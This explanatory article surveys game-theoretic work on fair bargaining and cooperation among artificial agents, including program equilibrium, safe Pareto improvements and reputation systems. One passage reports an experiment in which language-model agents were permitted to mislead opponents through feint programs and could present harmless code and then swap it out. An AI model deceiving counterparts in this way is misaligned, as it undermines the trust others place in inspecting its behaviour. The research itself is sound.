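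Suppose the other agent offers to cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, provided the first agent cooperates in all four. The payoffs would be (9, 14). Accepting would earn the first agent one point more than disagreement would, but Yudkowsky argues that it should refuse. Otherwise, any agent that knew its code would offer it only this bargain.

Now suppose the other agent honestly believes that (11, 13) is fair and that (12, 12) gives it too little. The first agent can accept (10, 11), but it should still refuse (11, 13), because accepting that would give others a reason to skew their ideas of fairness.

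| Proposed outcome (first agent, other agent) | Other agent's payoff compared with the fair 12 | First agent's response |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 14 | 2 more | Refuse |
| 11, 13 | 1 more | Refuse |
| 10, 11 | 1 less | Accept |

Under this rule, an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other agent also gets less than the fair outcome would give it. Here, the other agent gets 11, less than it would have got by agreeing to (12, 12). The deal also satisfies the rule by the other agent's standard, under which the first agent should have had 11 but gets only 10. Each may think the deal unfair, but both get more than 8.

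Each agent could prepare a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair and gets worse for both sides at every step, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Two agents with moderately different standards should be able to meet at some point on their lists. If the outcomes become too lopsided, the agent stops and accepts the disagreement outcome.

Whether an agent gains from skewed claims depends on how steeply its payoff falls when partners hold firm. Suppose a builder considers entering an agent that demands (11, 13) and gets 13 from partners that give in. If firm partners leave it with 11, more than half of its partners must give in for its average to exceed 12. If they leave it with 11.9, it breaks even when only one partner in eleven gives in. Yudkowsky makes the general point that the drop must be large enough that a few exploitable agents do not make it worthwhile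 for everyone else to shift their standards.

In an open system, the other side can also combine several reduced deals. Say a fair sale of 100 paperclips would leave a buyer 10 points better off. A seller facing a buyer with a different standard offers 50 paperclips at a lower price, which is worth 7 points to the buyer. But if the buyer can get the same deal from a second seller, it ends up with its 100 paperclips and 14 points instead of 10. Yudkowsky therefore says that an agent must take the other side's alternatives into account, which is difficult when it knows little about them.

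### One-time offers

A responder that faces a single take-it-or-leave-it offer cannot work its way down a list, but it can reject unfair offers at random some of the time. A participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post suggested accepting (11, 13) with a probability of 80%. Each agent gets 8 if the offer is rejected, so the other agent averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from the fair deal, and the responder averages 10.4. If the responder accepts with any lower probability, the other agent averages less than it would get from the fair deal.

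In general, if the proposer would get *o* from its offer, *f* from the fair deal and *d* from disagreement, the responder should accept with a probability just below (*f* − *d*)/(*o* − *d*). The table shows this probability for a $10 ultimatum game in which the responder considers an even split fair.

| Proposer keeps | Highest safe chance of acceptance | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
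|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
| $9 | 56% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

A proposer that honestly believes a 60–40 split is fair still reaches a deal about five times in six. A responder that always refused such offers would get nothing from that proposer, but always accepting them would soon lead to more of them.

As with any refusal in the ultimatum game, this works only if the proposer believes the responder will go through with it. The proposer must also know the probability in advance, and cannot learn it from one encounter.

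The calculation also requires the responder to know how much the proposer is claiming. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2022) models responders that observe claims imperfectly. Some conflict then occurs even if both sides know each other's preferences exactly, and noisier observation makes it more likely. In repeated dealings, responders can deter aggressive claims if the claimant sees the same signal of its claim that they do, but deterrence may be impossible if only the responders see it. A shared record of what each agent claimed could therefore prevent some conflicts, even without settling what was fair.

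### How large the penalty should be

Stuart Armstrong proposed a variant that wastes less. Each agent names the outcome it considers fair, and each receives what the other's proposal would give it. If the proposals are (12, 12) and (11, 13), the first agent gets 11 and the second gets 12. Each gets one point more than it would with (10, 11). Neither can gain by skewing its proposal, because the proposal affects only the other's payoff. In the (4, 1) game, the variant yields (2, 1), the most that unexploitable agents with those standards could get.

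The drawback is that an agent also loses nothing by being unreasonable. The second agent could propose an outcome that leaves the first with 8, and it would still get its 12. One critic in the discussion called agents "pirates" if they choose, among outcomes equally good for themselves, the one that is worst for others. A small error could also lead an agent that is merely indifferent to choose that outcome. An agent could also threaten a harsher proposal to extract concessions, without losing anything itself. Another participant replied that every scheme is open to this kind of blackmail.

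Yudkowsky's version deters exploitation because an agent that pushes the other side's payoff down also lowers its own. Armstrong's variant is the special case in which that penalty is zero. The discussion did not settle which is better. A larger penalty is a stronger deterrent, but it destroys more value when two honest agents disagree. Several participants argued that sophisticated agents that fully understood each other would shrink the penalty almost to zero. Agents in an open system rarely understand each other that well, so they have more reason to keep it.

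A formal version of the rule makes this loss easy to calculate. Each agent has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it does not consider itself exploited. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, so that mutual cooperation gives each agent 1. Suppose each agent thinks it should cooperate 90% of the time while its partner always cooperates. By that standard it deserves 1.1 and its partner 0.8. For every point it falls short of 1.1, it requires its partner to fall *k* points short of 0.8.

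The best outcome that both agents accept gives each of them (0.8 − 1.1*k*)/(1 − *k*).

| Penalty *k* | Payoff to each agent |
|---|---|
| 0 (Armstrong's variant) | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.77 |
| 0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |

Honest agents lose little from a small penalty, and most of their loss comes from the disagreement itself. A penalty of 0.1 is enough to restrain pirates, as well as mildly malicious agents who would give up less than a tenth of a point to take a point from someone else. Honest agents lose progressively more when the penalty has to deter more spiteful agents.

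The method works for any number of agents if each agent, whatever the others do, has some response that keeps the outcome within its fair set, and if these responses do not jump abruptly as the others' behaviour changes. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome lies in everyone's fair set. From this overlap, the agents choose an outcome that no other outcome in the overlap could improve on for one agent without hurting another.

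An agent's fair set protects only that agent. An unconditional cooperator considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. If it meets an agent whose only condition is that the other should not get more than it does, their fair sets overlap on the outcome in which the cooperator gets −1 and the other agent gets 2, and the method does not rule this outcome out.

### Where the fair point comes from

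All these proposals assume that an agent already has a standard of fairness. Yudkowsky calls the fair point "magical" and leaves open how to find it. Doubling all of an agent's payoffs does not change its choices, so equal numbers need not mean equal shares. One participant proposed maximizing the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, and said this was the only reasonable function that did not depend on the units of payoff. But Stastny and colleagues list another, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives agents gains in proportion to the most each could have gained.

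The ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value is an attempt to find a fair point that gives agents less reason to make threats. It is simplest when only one agent acts and the other can pay the one who acts. Suppose Bob chooses among three actions, with payoffs in dollars.

| Bob's action | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Work for himself | 0 | 41 |
| Work for both | 40 | 30 |
| Sabotage Alice | −60 | 35 |

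An older solution, the CoCo value, starts from the outcome if each side tried to get as far ahead of the other as possible, then splits the gains from cooperating instead. In that contest, Bob would sabotage Alice. Working for both instead raises their total from −$25 to $70, and an even split of the gain leaves Bob with $82.50 and Alice with −$12.50. Bob would get only $55.50 if he could not sabotage Alice, so this solution gives him a reason to acquire the ability to do so.

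Under the ROSE value, Alice pays Bob $11 to work for both of them, whether or not sabotage is an option. He ends up with $41, as much as he could earn by working for himself, and she gets $29.

When both agents can act, the calculation gives one of them the first move. That agent takes as much as it can while giving the other only what is needed to secure its cooperation, and the other takes whatever joint gain is left. The ROSE value averages the results for the two possible orders. In the (4, 1) game, the bargaining version selects the coin flip.

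Some threats still work under the ROSE value. An agent gains nothing by threatening to harm the other agent whatever it does, but it can gain by spoiling every option except the one it prefers. The gain depends on how much the threatener stands to win, not on how much damage it can do. The ROSE calculation also ignores money already spent. A baker with a finished loaf and no other buyer would get about a cent for it, however much the ingredients cost, so the baker would need to agree on a price before baking. Some bargaining games have more than one ROSE point, so the agents would still have to bargain over which one to use. And an agent that believes in equality or the largest total has no obvious reason to adopt the ROSE value instead.

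### Making disagreement less costly

Agents can also reduce the harm caused by a dispute over fairness without resolving it. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. These changes are "safe" because nobody has to predict how the bargaining would have gone. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) addresses the related problem of how to judge that one game is better than another without first deciding which equilibrium the players will reach.

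DiGiovanni's example involves two agents negotiating over the values of a future AI system. One demands a 50% share. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Under a safe improvement, both agents keep their demands, but each adds a clause committing it to fight without the device if the talks fail and the other has a similar clause. Both avoid the worst outcome without conceding anything. In another version, the agents simulate a war and honour the result instead of fighting.

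A surrogate goal does something similar for threats. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published it in 2017. A builder gives its agent an extra goal that does not matter to the builder, such as never being hit by a water gun. The agent gives in to threats against this goal exactly as often as it would to threats against its real goals. If the harmless threat is slightly easier to carry out, a threatener will prefer it, and any threat it carries out will do no real harm. The agent's concern has to be credible, though, because a threatener will not threaten it with the water gun if it suspects that the agent does not mind being hit.

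Agents may still decline an improvement that would benefit everyone, because an agent has less reason to moderate its demands if failed talks do less harm. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give conditions under which each agent would choose to take part anyway. Under these conditions, no agent ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the (4, 1) game, two agents that refused to concede would get at least (2, 1) instead of (0, 0). Each agent agrees only to fallbacks that give the other no more than it would have got by conceding, so neither gains by holding out. This is much the same principle as Yudkowsky's rule.

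The conditions are demanding. Agents must be able to verify how their counterparts would have behaved in other circumstances, and must not expect counterparts that decline the arrangement to bargain harder against those that accept it. DiGiovanni also acknowledges that one of the published algorithms is open to exploitation because it offers its fallback unconditionally. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) examines safe improvements based on commitments that others can verify afterwards, which may be easier to arrange between strangers.

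An exploiter could try to profit from the arrangement before bargaining begins. Suppose an agent would normally demand 50%, but demands 60% from everyone because it expects most counterparts to have agreed to a fallback that makes failed bargaining less harmful. A counterpart that checks whether its own participation changed the demand will find that it did not. But the expected fallback has raised the demand for everyone, so any counterpart without one faces a greater risk of conflict. DiGiovanni lists how to guard against this as an open question. According to another 2026 work listed in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, an agent may also decline safe improvements to look aggressive.

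## Telling fair agents from exploiters before acting

Punishment usually starts after an agent has lost something to its partner. An agent that could recognise an exploiter beforehand could refuse to cooperate with it, even in a single encounter where nobody can retaliate later. How well this works depends on how much agents can see of one another, which can range from a rough impression to the full source code.

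### When it pays to be constrained

The philosopher David Gauthier argued for this approach in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He distinguished two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser does whatever serves it best, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps to a fair joint plan even when it could gain by breaking it, but only with partners it believes are also constrained maximisers. It treats everyone else as a straightforward maximiser would.

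In a single prisoner's dilemma, straightforward maximisers seem to have the advantage because they can exploit constrained maximisers. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out Gauthier's reply. If agents can see one another's dispositions, constrained maximisers cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else, so straightforward maximisers cannot exploit them.

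Gauthier then drops the assumption of perfect visibility. He calls agents translucent if others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty. Let exploiting a partner be worth 1, being exploited 0, mutual cooperation *c* and mutual non-cooperation *d*. Three probabilities matter:

- *r* is the share of constrained agents in the population.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained agents recognise each other and cooperate.
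- *q* is the chance that a constrained agent fails to recognise a straightforward one, which does recognise it and exploits it.

An agent of either kind gets *d* unless something else happens. A constrained agent gains *c* − *d* when it cooperates with another and loses *d* when a straightforward one exploits it, so it expects

*d* + *rp*(*c* − *d*) − (1 − *r*)*qd*.

A straightforward agent gains 1 − *d* when it exploits a constrained one, so it expects *d* + *rq*(1 − *d*). The constrained agent does better when

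*p*/*q* > (1 − *d*)/(*c* − *d*) + (1 − *r*)*d*/(*r*(*c* − *d*)).

The first term on the right compares the gain from exploitation with the gain from cooperation. The second reflects the constrained agent's losses to exploiters, and it grows as constrained agents become rarer. If cooperation is worth 2/3 and non-cooperation 1/3, the right side simplifies to 1 + 1/*r*.

| Share of constrained agents | Required ratio of *p* to *q* | Highest tolerable *q* if *p* is 60% |
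|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.1 | 28% |
| 50% | 3 | 20% |
| 20% | 6 | 10% |
| 10% | 11 | 5.5% |

Suppose *p* is 60% and *q* is 10%. When half the population is constrained, a constrained agent averages 0.42 and a straightforward one 0.37. When only a tenth is constrained, the averages are 0.32 and 0.34, and the constrained agent would do better by never cooperating. A builder therefore has little reason to add the first constrained agent to a system of selfish agents unless that agent is very hard to deceive.

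### Mimicry and other objections

An exploiter gains by looking constrained. According to Esmaeili, Gauthier answers that anyone who wants the benefits of cooperation must learn to detect insincerity. But exploiters can also learn to hide it. Suppose constrained agents accept one another with probability *a* and accept exploiters with probability *b*, while exploiters recognise constrained agents with probability *a*. If these judgements are independent, the probability *p* that two constrained agents cooperate is *a*², and the probability *q* that an exploiter takes advantage of a constrained agent is *ab*, so *p*/*q* is *a*/*b*. If exploiters mimic constrained agents perfectly, *b* equals *a* and the ratio falls to 1. Constrained agents need a ratio above 1 to do better than exploiters, because exploitation is worth more than cooperation. With perfect mimicry they therefore do worse, whatever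 their share of the population.

Software can easily copy another agent's friendly messages or published description, so a useful sign of fairness has to be harder to fake. Examples include a long record of past conduct and the code that makes the decision.

People may reveal their intentions more easily. Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, suggest that people sometimes cooperate because they believe others might detect a decision to defect. Suppose a player in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 expects its partner to cooperate unless the partner detects a coming defection. Defecting then has a higher expected payoff than cooperating only if the chance of detection is below one half. Capraro and Halpern show that assuming players believe they might be detected accounts for many patterns in how people play the prisoner's dilemma, the public goods game and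 other games.

Even if agents could see each other's dispositions perfectly, they might not be able to predict whether they will cooperate. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, discusses this gap in Gauthier's argument. If two agents each cooperate only when they expect the other to, each may wait for the other, even when both know this about each other. Defining a constrained agent as one that cooperates with constrained agents avoids the waiting but is circular. Mintoff considers Richmond Campbell's proposal to use a separate property instead, such as being ready to return cooperation when moving second, which a builder could at least test for.

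Another objection is that the calculation treats the share *r* as fixed, but *r* changes if every builder does the same calculation and changes its agent accordingly. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single actor entering a population of simple rule-followers. An open system can resemble that situation until builders start replacing their agents.

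Constrained agents also have to decide how to respond to unfair offers. Gauthier wanted them to refuse any deal that gives them less than a fair share, so as not to invite such offers. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses a problem that Kraus and Coleman found with this policy. Agents that refuse unfair deals discourage others from offering them, but agents that accept such deals benefit from the deterrence without giving up any deals. The choice between refusing and accepting is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. In Koons's example, two agents get 2 each if both refuse unfair deals and 1 each if both accept them. If only one accepts, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

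Koons's remedy is to refuse to deal with tolerant agents as well. An agent following his rule deals only on fair terms and only with agents that follow the same rule. In the revised example, two such agents get 3 each, and one that switched to accepting unfair deals would get 1 because it would lose its fair partner. The rule works only if enough agents adopt it, because two tolerant agents get 2 each and neither has a reason to switch alone. Koons also notes that each conception of fairness produces a different version of the rule. Honest agents with different standards could therefore refuse to deal with one another.

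### Programs that read each other's code

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" in 2004 for a setting in which builders submit programs instead of moves. Each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. The programs are in equilibrium if neither builder could do better by submitting a different one. An agent in this setting cannot gain its partner's trust and then act differently, provided the code its partner reads is the code that runs.

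The earliest example of a cooperative program, which predates Tennenholtz's paper, cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies playing the prisoner's dilemma get 3 each, and a builder who submits any other program against it gets at most 1. But one extra space in one copy's code would make both defect, and builders who work independently will hardly ever write identical programs.

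FairBot, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues described in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), looks at what the other program does instead of how it is written. It searches for a formal proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so no opponent can exploit it.

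It is less obvious that two FairBots will cooperate, since each searches for a proof about the other. Let *A* be the statement that the first cooperates and *B* the statement that the second cooperates.

1. According to their code, *A* is true exactly when *B* has a proof, and *B* is true exactly when *A* has one.
2. If "*A* and *B*" had a proof, then *A* and *B* would each have one, and both programs would cooperate. So it is provable that "*A* and *B*" is true if it has a proof.
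3. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. "*A* and *B*" therefore has a proof, both programs find what they need, and both cooperate.

This removes the waiting problem that Mintoff discusses, and it works even if different people wrote the two FairBots.

Fairness can equivalently be defined in terms of betrayal. An agent betrays its partner if it defects even though there is a proof that the partner will cooperate. A fair agent defects only if it cannot rule out being betrayed, so it cooperates when it has a proof that its partner will cooperate. Fair agents therefore never betray anyone, and two that know this about each other can both safely cooperate.

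FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally. PrudentBot, from the same paper, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It needs a slightly stronger logical system for the second proof, because showing that FairBot defects against such a program depends on the consistency of the original system, which that system cannot prove itself.

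The table shows what each program scores in one round.

| Program | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector | Against an independently written FairBot | Against its own copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot takes 5 from a harmless program, which is hard to call fair. But this stops unconditional cooperators from spreading unnoticed among conditional ones. In the repeated game, that spread can eventually allow constant defectors to invade. PrudentBot's second test resembles Koons's refusal to deal with tolerant agents.

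### Where proofs fail

Suppose a builder wants to give strangers the benefit of the doubt, and slightly changes one of these programs so that it cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Surprisingly, two such programs defect against each other, as Critch, Dennis and Russell showed in 2022. Löb's theorem guarantees a proof that both will defect, by the same argument as before with defection in place of cooperation.

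No program does well against every opponent, either. A hostile or eccentric builder could submit a program that cooperates only with those it can prove would cooperate with a constant defector. FairBot and PrudentBot would each score 1 against it, while an unconditional cooperator would score 3.

A real program must also stop searching for a proof at some point. If an honest partner's code is too complicated, FairBot finds no proof and defects, which keeps it safe from exploitation but loses the cooperation. This would probably happen with most neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers and rarely allows a short proof.

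*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) lists further obstacles to full transparency. Full transparency is rare in practice, and a neural network cannot easily take another network as large as itself as input. Program games, in which agents read each other's code, also have many equilibria, including very unequal ones and some that are worse for everyone than the game's ordinary equilibrium, so reading each other's code makes fair outcomes possible but does not guarantee them.

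### Cooperating with similar agents

Oesterheld and colleagues study agents that see only a number indicating how different their decision rules are. A mediator might supply this number, or the agents might learn that they come from the same code base.

In one example, an agent that cooperates gives its partner 3, and an agent that defects gets 1. Each agent has a threshold. It observes the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, and cooperates if that total is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, both agents always cooperate and get 3 each.

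Suppose one builder lowers its agent's threshold to 0.9, hoping to defect occasionally. The agent now defects 20% of the time, which adds 0.2 to its payoff. But the gap between the thresholds makes its partner defect 10% of the time, which takes away 0.3, so the agent's average payoff falls from 3 to 2.9. An agent with a threshold of 0 always defects, and so does its partner, so it gets 1. The incentive against lowering the threshold works here because cooperating gives the partner more than twice what the cooperator gives up. Mutual defection is also still an equilibrium.

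Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives each player at least its security value, as full transparency can. These outcomes can be lopsided, with one agent always cooperating and the other cooperating two thirds of the time. They also prove that the best equilibria give both players equal payoffs under certain conditions. The game must treat both players alike, and each player's action must affect the payoffs independently of the other's. The measure must be symmetric and lowest for exact copies, and a high reading must reveal little about the other agent. Under these conditions, a builder whose agent earned less than its partner could do better by submitting a copy of the partner's program.

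They also tested the idea with neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, where full cooperation scores −1 and full defection −5. When two networks took turns learning the best reply to each other, all 26 runs ended at or close to mutual defection. When the researchers first trained each network to do well both against a copy of itself and against random networks, 26 of 28 runs ended in partial cooperation. The average score over all 28 was −2.77, and the two players' scores differed by about 0.04.

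After the preparatory training, the networks cooperated almost fully, but they partly unlearned this while training against each other. Oesterheld and colleagues also warn that learning to distinguish copies from random networks may not prepare an agent for trained, uncooperative opponents. A mimic would be such an opponent. Similarity is also an imperfect sign of fairness, because an honest agent with an unusual design may look as dissimilar as an exploiter.

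### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can assess a program by reading its code, without a formal proof. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on programs that used randomness. Models can therefore often spot a program that exploits opponents who always cooperate, but the test didn't measure whether they can predict how it treats other strategies.

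In the main experiment, pairs of agents running the open-weight model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. At each of ten stages, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the results so far, described a strategy, and turned it into Python code. The two programs then played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma or a version of Coins. Each program could read its opponent's current code while playing.

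Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave each agent one of three objectives, all of which included maximising its own score. Payoff-maximising agents had no other aim. Cooperative agents also had to avoid manipulating or harming their opponent, though they could defend themselves. Deceptive agents were allowed to mislead their opponent, including through the code it would read.

A second model, GPT-4o, classified the strategies. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponent's earlier program and sometimes copied parts of it. Deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponent most often, and only they regularly used feints, which are programs written mainly to mislead.

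Both of the other kinds of agent gained only moderately at the cooperative programs' expense, and deceptive agents did not substantially outscore their opponents. In general, every kind of agent earned the most with a cooperative partner.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to calculate how a mixed population would evolve if more successful kinds became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable, so which kind takes over depends on the starting mix, much as Gauthier's condition depends on the share of constrained agents. In Coins, payoff-maximising agents displaced both other kinds. They suggest that cooperation did better in the prisoner's dilemma because strategies like tit-for-tat are easy to write, while a good strategy for Coins has to track positions on a grid.

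These results are weaker evidence for the value of reading code than they first appear. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler and relied on the opponent's past moves, so much of the protection probably came from ordinary reciprocity. The model was also never shown the program its agent was about to face. Only the Python code it had written in advance could inspect that program, and such code analyzes programs much more crudely than the model does. A deceptive agent could therefore show a harmless program at one stage and submit a different one at the next.

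## Reputation, and newcomers who have none

An agent that cannot inspect a stranger's code may still learn how the stranger has treated others. If agents share this information, one that cheats a partner loses the help of the next, even if no two agents meet twice. Researchers call this indirect reciprocity. It requires that agents judge one another's conduct sensibly and that each agent has a past that others can judge.

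### Judging those who punish

Indirect reciprocity combines an action rule, which an agent uses to decide whom to help, with a judging rule, which observers use to decide how an act changes an agent's reputation. In the simplest models, each agent's reputation is either good or bad, and everyone agrees on which it is.

Most studies use the donation game, in which a donor can give up some of its own points to give a recipient a larger number. Suppose helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 5, and each agent has one chance to give and one to receive per round. Discriminators help recipients in good standing and refuse the others. When they all help one another, each gains 4 points per round. An agent that always refuses keeps its point, but it soon loses its good standing and gains nothing.

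Image scoring, the most obvious judging rule, treats helping as good and refusing as bad. A discriminator that refuses to help a defector therefore gets a bad reputation. It saves 1 by refusing but loses the 5 it would have received next. An unconditional cooperator, which helps everyone, keeps its good reputation and does better, so unconditional cooperators tend to spread.

As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, unconditional cooperators make a population vulnerable to defectors. If they make up a share *u* of the population, a lone defector earns 5*u* per round while a discriminator earns about 4, so defecting earns more once *u* passes 80%. A good judging rule therefore has to protect discriminators from two kinds of entrant, which Smit describes in *Cooperation and Fairness in Systems of Indirect Reciprocity* as defectors, and cooperators who do not enforce the norm.

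Other judging rules take the recipient's standing into account. The table shows the reputation a donor gets under four of them.

| Judging rule | Helps a good recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
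| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |

Under Simple Standing, a discriminator can refuse to help a bad recipient and keep its good reputation. Stern Judging also allows this, but it gives a bad reputation to donors that help bad recipients, including unconditional cooperators. Under Shunning, a donor that meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not it helps.

### Which pairs of rules resist both

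Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026) report the most complete search so far in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*. An action rule in their model depends on the agent's own reputation and its partner's, which allows 16 rules. A judging rule depends on both reputations and both actions, which allows 65,536. They tested all 1,048,576 combinations of an action rule and a judging rule in prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts and snowdrift games (another name for Chicken).

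With error rates of 2%, 1,024 pairs of action and judging rules were both highly cooperative and highly stable. In all of them, agents in good standing cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. The judging rule in each pair is consistent with the action rule: if an agent's partner follows the action rule, observers call the agent good exactly when it follows the rule too. This gives followers good standing more often than other agents, so they can direct their cooperation to one another.

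Peña and colleagues then proved which pairs are stable when agents never fail to carry out an intended action and observers rarely misjudge. The table shows how many pairs pass each successive test.

| Test | Pairs that pass |
|---|---|
| Nearly everyone cooperates and has a good name | 114,688 |
| Unconditional defectors cannot invade in any of the games | 12,800 |
| Unconditional cooperators cannot invade either | 4,608 |
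| No other action rule can invade | 256 |

The "leading eight", pairs that earlier researchers identified in the donation game, all pass the test against defectors. Four of them fail against unconditional cooperators because their judging rules approve of cooperating with a bad partner. This approval does no harm in a prisoner's dilemma, where a discriminator earns more by defecting against a bad partner that cooperates. In a stag hunt, however, cooperating with a partner that cooperates earns the most, so an unconditional cooperator gains by cooperating with bad partners, and under these rules it keeps its good reputation.

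The 256 remaining pairs all use the same action rule, which Peña and colleagues call the contrite discriminator.

| Own standing | Partner's standing | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | Cooperate |
| Good | Bad | Defect |
| Bad | Good | Cooperate |
| Bad | Bad | Cooperate |

In the simplest version, observers call an agent good if it did what the table prescribes and bad if it did not. An ordinary discriminator differs only in the last row, where it defects. Consider a snowdrift game in which mutual cooperation gives each agent 6, mutual defection gives each 0, and a lone defector gets 7 while its partner gets 4. Suppose two agents in bad standing meet in a population of ordinary discriminators. Both defect, regain good standing and get 6 each in the next round, for a total of 6 each. An agent that cooperates instead gets 4, but observers call it bad for doing so. In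 the next round a good partner defects against it, and it gets 4 again. Its total is 8, which is more than the discriminators' 6, so contrite agents can invade.

If everyone is contrite, two agents in bad standing cooperate and earn 6 in each of the two rounds, a total of 12. If one of them defects instead, it earns 7 and then 4, a total of 11. An agent that lost its good standing by mistake can therefore regain it, and has no reason to defect.

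Peña and colleagues test a rare entrant in a population where everyone else follows the same two rules, so their results don't cover a population where a third of members follow other rules. They assume that mutual cooperation gives the highest total payoff, which excludes the Chicken game from earlier sections, where taking turns gives a higher total. They also assume that everyone has the same opinion of each agent. If one agent thinks a stranger is bad and another thinks the stranger is good, the first agent's justified refusal to cooperate looks to the second like an unprovoked defection.

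### Majorities and minorities

A system can have high average cooperation and still exclude some of its members. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) divided a population into a 90% majority and a 10% minority that differed only in visible group membership. Agents could act differently towards their own group and the other, and observers could use a different judging rule for each. Smit and Santos measured fairness as the worse-off group's average payoff divided by the better-off group's.

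Suppose 90% of agents form a majority who help only one another, and the remaining 10% help nobody. Two agents who meet at random both belong to the majority 81% of the time, so the cooperation rate is close to 81%. Yet minority agents earn nothing, and fairness is zero. Smit and Santos found that some judging rules can keep such an outcome stable.

The researchers checked all 65,536 combinations of a judging rule and an action rule for each group. Helping again lowered the helper's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 5. The majority could still cooperate when the minority always defected, but the minority could not sustain cooperation, even among its own members, when the majority always defected.

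The payoffs explain the difference. An agent's reputation lasts until it next has the chance to help someone, and in that time it can expect about one chance to receive help. If the majority never helps, a minority agent can receive help only when the donor is also from the minority, which happens 10% of the time. A good reputation is then worth at most 0.5, less than the cost of helping. For a majority agent whose group cooperates, it is worth up to 4.5. Any small group of fair agents that enters a large uncooperative system faces this problem, unless its members can meet more often than they would by chance.

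The fairest and most cooperative outcomes required observers to use Simple Standing or Stern Judging both within and between groups, though not necessarily the same rule for both. Some judging rules that distinguished between groups sustained high fairness and cooperation, while some that ignored groups were fair but produced little cooperation. Cooperation collapsed when observers used image scoring within groups, but it could remain high when they used image scoring only between groups, which may be useful when outsiders' reputations are hard to obtain.

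Several judging rules that had looked good in the stability analysis no longer reliably produced both cooperation and fairness when agents learned by trial and error. Smit and Santos simulated 45 majority and 5 minority agents for 250,000 interactions, with the benefit of being helped raised to ten times what the helper gave up. Cooperation fell on average, but very little under Stern Judging and its close variants. When the benefit was smaller, even Stern Judging often failed unless some agents started out cooperative. A designer who wants fair treatment of a minority may therefore need to choose the right judging rule and also add agents that already follow the norm.

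### When agents lie about one another

Reputations also depend on honest reports. In Sen's package-delivery system, agents could use each other's opinions to avoid doing a selfish agent even a first favour, but a selfish agent could slander others to look better by comparison. Sen's agents therefore learned whose opinions to trust, which helped them resist both single liars and groups that lied together.

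Feldman, Lai and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks*, show how much agents lose if they rely only on their own experience. In their simulations, an agent loses 1 point by providing a service and the recipient gains 7, so full cooperation averages 6 per round. A reciprocal strategy based on private records averaged 3.7 in a population of 60 and only 0.5 in a population of 120. Agents in a large population rarely meet the same partner again, and an agent that receives help often can't return it to the agent that gave it. If A has helped C, C has helped B, and A now asks B for help, B needs to know that A helped C.

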